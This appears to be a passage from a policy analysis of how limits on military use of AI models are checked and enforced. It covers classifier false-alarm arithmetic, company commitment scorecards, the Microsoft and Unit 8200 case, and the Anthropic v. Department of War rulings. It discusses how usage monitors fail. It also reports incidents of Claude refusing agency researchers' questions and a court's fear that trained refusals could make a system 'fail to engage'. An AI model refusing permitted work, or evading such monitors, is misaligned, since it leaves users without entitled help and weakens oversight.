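Secrecy also prevents others from repeating a check. When a researcher reports a flaw in a public model, other researchers can try the same prompts and find out if the report is wrong. An official who reports that a classified model passed its tests usually cannot publish the prompts, the answers or the failure rate, so outsiders have to judge the finding by the reputation of the office that made it.

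Employees who notice a breach in classified work have fewer people they can tell. A company's whistleblowing policy can protect them from dismissal, but it cannot authorise them to disclose classified information. They can lawfully report to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but they could go to prison for leaking to a newspaper.

The department could publish some information without helping an enemy, including the usage terms in each contract, the number of exceptions it had requested, and whether an inspector had examined compliance. OpenAI's agreement came with a smaller step towards openness. OpenAI said the department planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI described the group as a forum for dialogue and mentioned no power to inspect.

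### Ten prompts in a million

OpenAI bases its claim of independent verification partly on classifiers. Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare.

Suppose that military staff send a model one million prompts a day and that ten of them are for a prohibited use. The classifier catches 95 per cent of prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones. Each day it produces:

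- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000

The share of alerts that are true is:

Share true = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the proportion of prompts that are prohibited, *s* is the proportion of prohibited prompts that the classifier catches, and *f* is the proportion of permitted prompts that it wrongly flags. With p = 0.00001, s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, about 0.095 per cent of alerts, or roughly one in 1,050, are for prohibited prompts. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each alert, checking them all takes 500 hours a day, which would require about 63 people with security clearances working eight-hour shifts.

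Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more of the prohibited prompts, which would add at most one true alert every two days. If the classifier wrongly flagged one permitted prompt in 10,000 instead of one in 100, there would be about 110 alerts a day, which a small team could handle, and roughly one in 12 would be true. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

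A monitor can also look for patterns across an account's prompts. Suppose the million prompts come from 50,000 people who each send 20, and one person sends all ten prohibited prompts. That person will almost certainly trigger at least five alerts in a day. If the errors are random, someone innocent in the whole workforce will do so only about once every two weeks. But real errors are not random, and an analyst who lawfully studies foreign terrorists all day will trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. The method also fails if an integrator's software sends everyone's prompts through a single account.

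The assumed catch rate of 95 per cent is also generous. The developer needs examples of prohibited prompts to measure the rate, and for classified work it may have only examples it wrote itself.

The prompt often omits the purpose, which is a harder problem. An analyst might ask the model to list everyone who appears in more than three of 40 attached documents. Whether this is prohibited surveillance depends on whether the people are Americans, how the agency got the documents, whether it already had a reason to suspect anyone, and what it does with the list. Most of that information is in a case file or a legal authorisation that the classifier never receives. Evidence on autonomous weapons is even harder to obtain, because the best proof that a person approved an attack is a record in the weapon's control system of who approved it and when.

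Classifiers are therefore most useful for limits whose breach is visible in the text, such as a ban on instructions for making a nerve agent. For limits that depend on purpose, an inspector would learn more by reading the full files of a random sample of cases than by having a classifier score every prompt. But random samples are bad at finding rare events. An inspector who reads 1,000 prompts chosen at random from the million has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one of the ten. Sampling operations or databases works better than sampling prompts, because there are far fewer operations and databases to check.

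### Grading companies on their promises

Outsiders have had more success in checking commitments that companies are supposed to keep in public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study. It covers eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to test their models, protect model weights and report on risks. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave points only for evidence they could find in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

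The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Google 77, while Apple came last with 13. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the Pentagon, scored 37 per cent each. Wang and colleagues caution that some of the commitments fit such companies poorly because these companies mostly do not develop their own models. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as both 17 and 22.9 per cent. Only 17 is possible, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average cannot exceed 21 per cent.

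These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets no points, even though the companies had promised to publish only some of this information. The wording was vague enough that the two people scoring each indicator initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions. The scorers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other behaviour contradicted it.

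None of the 30 indicators covers military sales. The closest is whether a company reports inappropriate uses of its model, which every company except Apple met. A developer could meet it by publishing a usage policy and then exempt its military customers from that policy. Another indicator, on sharing information with governments, explicitly excludes government purchases. A developer can sell a model to a government department without telling the government about the model's risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met this indicator, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, test their models directly.

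The Future of Life Institute's index has covered military use only since its summer 2026 edition. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. Military use is one of 37 indicators and is in the "current harms" area, along with safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking.

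The index has no separate score for military use. Reviewers chose how much weight to give it, so readers cannot infer a company's military record from its grade. If a reviewer had weighted the nine indicators for current harms equally, military use would have made up about 2 per cent of the overall result. Anthropic got the best grade for current harms, a B-, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements" and recommended stronger safeguards for them.

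The evidence on military use is also weaker than on other subjects. The Future of Life Institute warns that some entries rest on contested or unverified reports, and it generally has to assume that companies' own statements are true. Its survey has sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, but none on military customers. It would help to ask companies whether they can see prompts from military users, which of their public restrictions their military terms omit, and how many exceptions they have granted.

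Neither study can therefore establish whether a developer keeps its limits on military use. SaferAI, a non-profit that supplied the index's indicators for safety frameworks, rates what companies have published about managing risk. Those ratings are even less direct evidence of how a military customer behaves.

### A safety policy rewritten in the week of the deadline

One reason to watch public commitments as well as military ones is that a developer dependent on military revenue could relax a rule for everyone, either to please the customer or to avoid explaining an exception. The most discussed example is from February 2026.

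On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from covered government purchases. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic's old policy said it should pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reported that the new policy dropped this. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

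Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.
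- One company could not meet the strictest requirements by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggested to Time that safety motivated the change more than competition did, according to CP24. He argued that it would help no one if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

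None of these reasons mentions the Pentagon. An unnamed source told CNN's Duffy and Eadicicco that the rewrite was unrelated to the talks with the Pentagon, but the version of their story that CP24 carried called the connection unclear. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presented the rewrite as following the Pentagon's pressure campaign.

The timing proves only that both things happened on the same day. Anthropic could hardly have written a new policy, a roadmap and a first risk report after a meeting that day. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which would mean he started well before the dispute began in autumn 2025. He thought the old policy could have forced Anthropic to pause for years while its rivals continued. Critics had also noticed a loosening earlier. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective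 Altruism Forum in May 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.

The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy also did not give Hegseth what he wanted. He was demanding that Anthropic remove two restrictions on use, and the policy covers how Anthropic develops and protects its models. Two days later Anthropic publicly refused his demand. If it had been weakening the policy to keep the contract, it would have had little reason to give up the contract over the restrictions.

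But the two sides had been exchanging emails since December, so pressure from the dispute could still have influenced the rewrite's final wording or release date. The same administration had also helped create the anti-regulatory climate that Anthropic cited. Dated drafts and board minutes might settle the question, but neither is public. Karnofsky's account is useful because he was there, but he was also defending his own work.

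Comparison with other developers suggests that competition led to the weaker commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and none of them was in a public fight with the Pentagon. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. But all four companies were also seeking military customers, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. That would require a leading developer that faced the same competition but sold nothing to armed forces, and there is no such company in the index's top four.

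Military sales may well put pressure on civilian commitments, but this case is weak evidence of that. Google's withdrawal of its weapons pledge in 2025 is a better example, because Google's post linked the new principles to national security. However, it does not show that a particular contract caused the change.

Opinions differ on whether the new policy is easier to check. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, valued the greater transparency and thought it better to admit constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. It also noted that the roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also preferred an open retreat to a silent one, but concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments.

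The provision for outside review could help with military models, since reviewers would see the risk reports with few or no redactions. But Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet require such a review. The company may also withhold material from the public to comply with the law, including secrecy rules. Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

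### Testers and auditors on the government side

The US government has better access than any outsider, so the quality of checking depends heavily on how many people it employs to do it and how independent they are. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which Congress created in 1983, examines whether major weapons and systems work in realistic conditions. It is separate from the armed services and reports to both the secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. The department later proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

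Hegseth defended the cuts by arguing that the office duplicated the armed services' own tests and slowed down new weapons. Some duplication is likely in any large organisation. But a service that wants a system quickly has an interest in good test results. General-purpose models also need more testing than most equipment, because each has many uses and developers replace them often. The department was adopting these models more widely when it cut the office, which now has fewer people to do more work.

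Inspection would still be necessary alongside testing. The testing office can find out whether a model misidentifies vehicles in fog, but investigating whether an intelligence unit used the model on Americans is normally a job for an inspector general. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Their offices kept working, but inspectors general who can lose their jobs so easily have a reason to avoid confrontation.

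The government has also sought earlier access to new models. A June 2026 presidential order may give it up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That is enough time to test for known dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but probably not for new laboratory studies of biological risk. Early access would let officials learn what a model can do, but it would not help the developer or anyone else check whether officials later kept to the developer's terms.

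A voluntary accord with the White House offers another possible check, though it is not legally enforceable. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

An auditor under the accord would probably not see most classified work. A company can open its own files to an auditor, but only the government can grant access to a classified network, and it would have to agree that the auditor needed to know how its forces used the model. Anthropic could not show an auditor the department's prompts because it does not have them. At OpenAI, the auditor could ask how the company sets its classifiers, but would need the government's permission to read a classified prompt that the classifiers had flagged.

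Auditors could still do useful work outside the classified networks. They could compare a company's public red lines with its signed contracts, check whether it delivered the safeguards it promised, and ask what it did when an employee raised a concern. The government could also give a few auditors security clearances and let them examine a sample of operations. A public summary would then report how many operations they checked and how many broke the terms. For that, the department would have to accept outsiders examining its operations on behalf of its suppliers, which it has so far treated as interference.

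## What happens when limits are breached or disputed

A supplier that discovers a breach can suspend the customer's access, terminate the contract, or decline to renew it. It could also sue for damages, but money paid to the supplier does little to repair the harm to the people the customer spied on or attacked.

Suspension is the fastest remedy, but it requires the supplier to be able to switch the model off. OpenAI probably can in its cloud, but Anthropic cannot once it has delivered Claude Gov. NSPM-11 also tells agencies not to let companies have the power to switch off systems that US forces depend on.

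Terminating a government contract is harder for a supplier than terminating a commercial one. Under standard US procurement terms, a supplier in a dispute generally has to keep working while officials or a court consider its claim, and it may itself be in breach if it stops. Agreements outside the standard rules can give suppliers more freedom. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the department broke the terms, but the extracts it published do not include a termination clause.

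Declining to renew a contract carries the least legal risk, but the supplier has to wait for it to expire, and the customer may continue the same use with another supplier. Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, and Palantir took over the work.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Journalists supplied the evidence in the best-documented case of a large supplier enforcing its terms against a military customer. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes.

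Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after reviewing its work for the Israeli military, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August reports, it opened another review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

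The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages between staff. They did not read anything the Israeli military had stored, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not look at their content. Business records can show how much storage a customer bought, where it was and which AI services the customer used, but not whether a file contains a phone call or whose call it is.

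On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. He acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things Microsoft could not check without breaking its promise of privacy. The business records and the leaks were therefore much more useful together than either would have been alone.

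Microsoft disabled some subscriptions held by one unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services, but did not end its relationship with the Israeli military. Smith said the decision would not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region.

Microsoft enforced its rule, but the decision probably did not stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, several weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

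This case was easier for Microsoft than a similar one would be for most AI developers. Microsoft hosted the service, so it had records to examine and could switch off one unit's subscriptions without affecting the rest of the ministry. The rule also applied to every customer, and this customer was a foreign government with little power to punish an American company.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

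In its dispute with Anthropic, the Department of War wanted to remove two limits it had already accepted, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side was trying to prove a breach. The talks began in autumn 2025, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the two sides' private emails as consistently respectful.

The public argument was less polite. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Hegseth said his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

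Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

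At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave departments that relied on it, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have forced a company that sold boots to the army to stop using Claude for its accounting.

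Agencies with no part in the dispute began to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that he was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Department of Energy officials responsible for nuclear security issued stop-work orders.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum setting out the risk. On 3 March, Hegseth signed determinations under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

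Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because § 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The company challenged everything else in a district court in California.

The early rulings were split. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* in the Northern District of California blocked the presidential and departmental orders and the § 3252 designation while her case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 exclusion, so the department could still keep Anthropic out under that section. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against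 interfering with military procurement during a war.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Much of the difference between the final rulings comes from the wording of the two laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
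| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to two of three appeals judges |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin held that Congress wrote § 3252 to deal with covert acts, such as a hostile supplier hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the department move to another vendor. She saw no basis for inferring that a supplier who is stubborn in a negotiation might secretly sabotage its product. If distrust were enough to invoke it, the law would hardly restrict the secretary.

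She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The secretary must consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees contained no such discussion. The department's own rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote this one, although he held a different post and was still negotiating with the company.

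The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its ordinary sense, which does not require bad intent. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the test is how a supplier's action affects the product's function, regardless of the reason for it.

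Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law required the same kind of malicious intent as § 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), so the department had used it unlawfully. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is a different matter. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is evidently a slip.)

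Each side can find support in the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and the word would be unnecessary there if the whole list already required malice. But lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows two kinds of deliberate harm and one that sounds like theft. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

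The majority's reading is also broad enough to cover a manufacturer whose software stops a pilot from overheating an engine and a developer whose model declines to explain how to make sarin, because both limit what their products can do. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary, but Steptoe reports that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour and asked only whether that finding was reasonable.

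### Could Claude have let the department down?

The D.C. Circuit relied on two incidents as evidence of a real risk. In one, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. This was almost certainly the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov. The other was a disagreement over whether the terms of use allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad.

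The two courts understood the second incident differently. According to Steptoe's summary of the appeals ruling, Anthropic had asserted that the operation would violate its terms. Judge Lin found only that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use, and that the company had told the department before the orders of 27 February that it had no objection. The appeals majority reasoned that the department had been left unsure. Katsas wrote that a defence system dependent on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

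This fear is more plausible than the government's original claim, since abandoned, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle. A trained refusal is already part of the model when the department receives it, and no set of tests can cover every question an officer might ask. But the department tests each version of Claude Gov before using it, and it gave Judge Lin no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

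The same fear applies to other AI companies. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the public versions of several competitors refuse military questions more often than Claude does. If a future secretary fell out with OpenAI, the majority's reasoning could arguably justify calling that company a supply-chain risk too, because of the classifiers it says it controls.

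### Punishment for speech or for refusing terms?

The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to explain by the wording of the statutes, because both applied the First Amendment. The government may not punish a company for criticising it, but it may decline to buy from a company that rejects its terms. Anthropic had criticised the government and rejected its terms in the same week.

Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic's criticism had caused the punishment. The two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a threat, and the orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found that the harm resulted from its refusal to accept a contract term the department considered essential.

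The timing of the orders doesn't show whether Hegseth was reacting to Amodei's statement or to the dispute over contract terms. The orders came a day after the statement, but that was also the day Hegseth's deadline expired, and he had tied his threat to the contract terms two days before the statement. If he had cared only about the terms, he would have acted at about the same time. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is also weaker evidence of bad faith than Judge Lin suggests, since a customer can depend on a product and still distrust its supplier.

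The government's statements are better evidence for her view. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and neither he nor Trump identified a fault in the model. The breadth of the orders also supports her view, because barring a housing agency from using Claude does not make weapons more reliable.

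Both courts could be partly right, because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from one department's purchasing, which is close to an ordinary refusal to do business. Judge Lin also reviewed an order to the whole government and an attempted boycott by private companies. A dispute over contract terms does not explain measures that broad. But her finding of retaliation also covered the § 3252 designation, which had much the same basis as the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld, so the two rulings cannot be fully reconciled.

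The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted. Judge Lin ruled that the government owed the company notice and a chance to reply beforehand, unless the matter was urgent, because it had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. In a reply, Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had a "backdoor" into deployed models. The D.C. Circuit considered prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards sufficient, and Hegseth had certified an urgent national security interest.

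That claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with a six-month phase-out. Anthropic made this point to the appeals court, noting that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude while banning other contractors from using it. The department could answer that removing software from systems that depend on it takes time, particularly in wartime. Even so, if the department intends to keep using Claude until the end of summer, it can probably wait a week to hear from Anthropic.

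In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute agreed that national security cannot end judicial review, but objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer had also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

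### What a supplier can still refuse

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and appeals courts grant very few such requests, but the panel was divided and another court has issued a conflicting ruling, which improves Anthropic's chances.

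The measures against Anthropic stood as follows in early December.

| Measure | What it did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Lin found it retaliatory and enjoined agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Told military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic | Set aside; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
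| Designation under § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from procurement for national security systems | Set aside |
| Exclusion under § 4713 | Excludes Anthropic from the department's supply chain, including as a subcontractor | Upheld; request for rehearing pending |

A supplier may therefore refuse a military customer's terms, and the customer may buy elsewhere. Neither court questioned this, and Judge Lin repeated that the department could choose another vendor and lawfully end its contracts. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

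It is unsettled what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that declines one clause can lose both its sales to the department and its place in other contractors' products for the department. The win in California was of limited help to Anthropic's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put them at risk. The Pentagon had taken the same position in September, when it told the appeals court that the two designations were distinct actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

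The reach of the surviving exclusion is unclear. Steptoe noted in October that the department had not posted a formal order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department had also suggested that some contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work unrelated to a government contract, a restriction that may go beyond the statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* still advises contractors to treat the exclusion as a current obligation and to look for indirect uses of Claude.

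Under the appeals ruling, training a limit into a model is legally riskier for a developer than only writing it into a contract, because the majority treated training as the manipulation, and a contractual promise alone is harder to describe that way. The ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to abandon trained limits, which work without anyone having to detect a breach. A supplier could reduce the risk by listing its model's known refusals before the sale and letting the customer test them, though the department tested Claude and excluded Anthropic anyway.

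Contractors could also become more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Lyskawa (2026) in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The public knows most of what it does about Anthropic's military terms because the company argued in public and then went to court. If a supplier gave way in private, there would be no such record.

### Employees

Employee protest had its greatest effect in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven and published its pledge on weapons. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, and Google signed the agreement anyway. It had withdrawn from the Pentagon's drone-swarm challenge in February, reportedly after an ethics review, so internal concern may still stop individual projects.

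One explanation for the change is that Google has more to lose by refusing than it did in 2018. Maven was a small contract that it could drop without losing much. By 2026 a refusal could affect its standing with the whole government, as had just happened to Anthropic. The 2018 protesters also had a single, easily described project to oppose, whereas general access to a model has no obvious victim until something goes wrong.

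Microsoft workers protested for months against sales to the Israeli military, and the company fired several of them in August 2025 after a sit-in at Smith's office. A month later, it disabled the services. The protests kept attention on the sales, but Microsoft attributed its decision to press reports and its own review.

Employees of rival companies also supported Anthropic in court. In California, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers, and Judge Lin cited their brief as evidence of a chilling effect. A brief from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, did not persuade the majority of judges in Washington.

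### Investors and customers

Investors have so far had little visible effect on the terms of military sales. A group that included Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Other investors told the company they were worried about the blacklisting. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real harm because its revenue and valuation rose in the following months. Judge Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then. The rise in valuation does suggest that investors did not regard the refusal itself as ruinous.

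Customers reacted faster, and their fear helped the government. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-military work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These are the company's own figures, given in a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut them.

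Contractors had practical reasons to be afraid. A firm that had used Claude to write part of a product could not easily tell whether it had to rewrite that part. TechNet and three other groups, filing as Industry Trade Associations (2026), supported Anthropic in the appeal, but this did not change the outcome in Washington. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), later criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for adding to contractors' uncertainty. The four groups' members include competitors who might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion, so their support suggests that many companies fear the same treatment.

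### Rivals

Competition influenced what happened to the disputed limits more than any of these groups did. OpenAI agreed terms with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and Google followed in April. The department had several suppliers willing to accept "any lawful use" or something close to it, and a supplier's refusal is a much weaker threat when the customer can sign with another supplier the same day.

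Even so, Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms its rivals accepted. OpenAI added its clause against tracking Americans with purchased data three days after the ultimatum expired, while the subject was widely covered in the press. Nobody outside the negotiations can show that the refusal led to the clause, but the department had a clear interest in showing that Anthropic's concerns were unnecessary.

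A supplier has more leverage when it offers something its rivals do not. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would provide Mythos, a new model with unusual cybersecurity skills, to selected organisations for defensive work. Ten days later Amodei had talks with senior White House officials about working together, described in the court record as "productive and constructive". According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, was beginning to deploy Mythos. The department was still defending its exclusion of Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.
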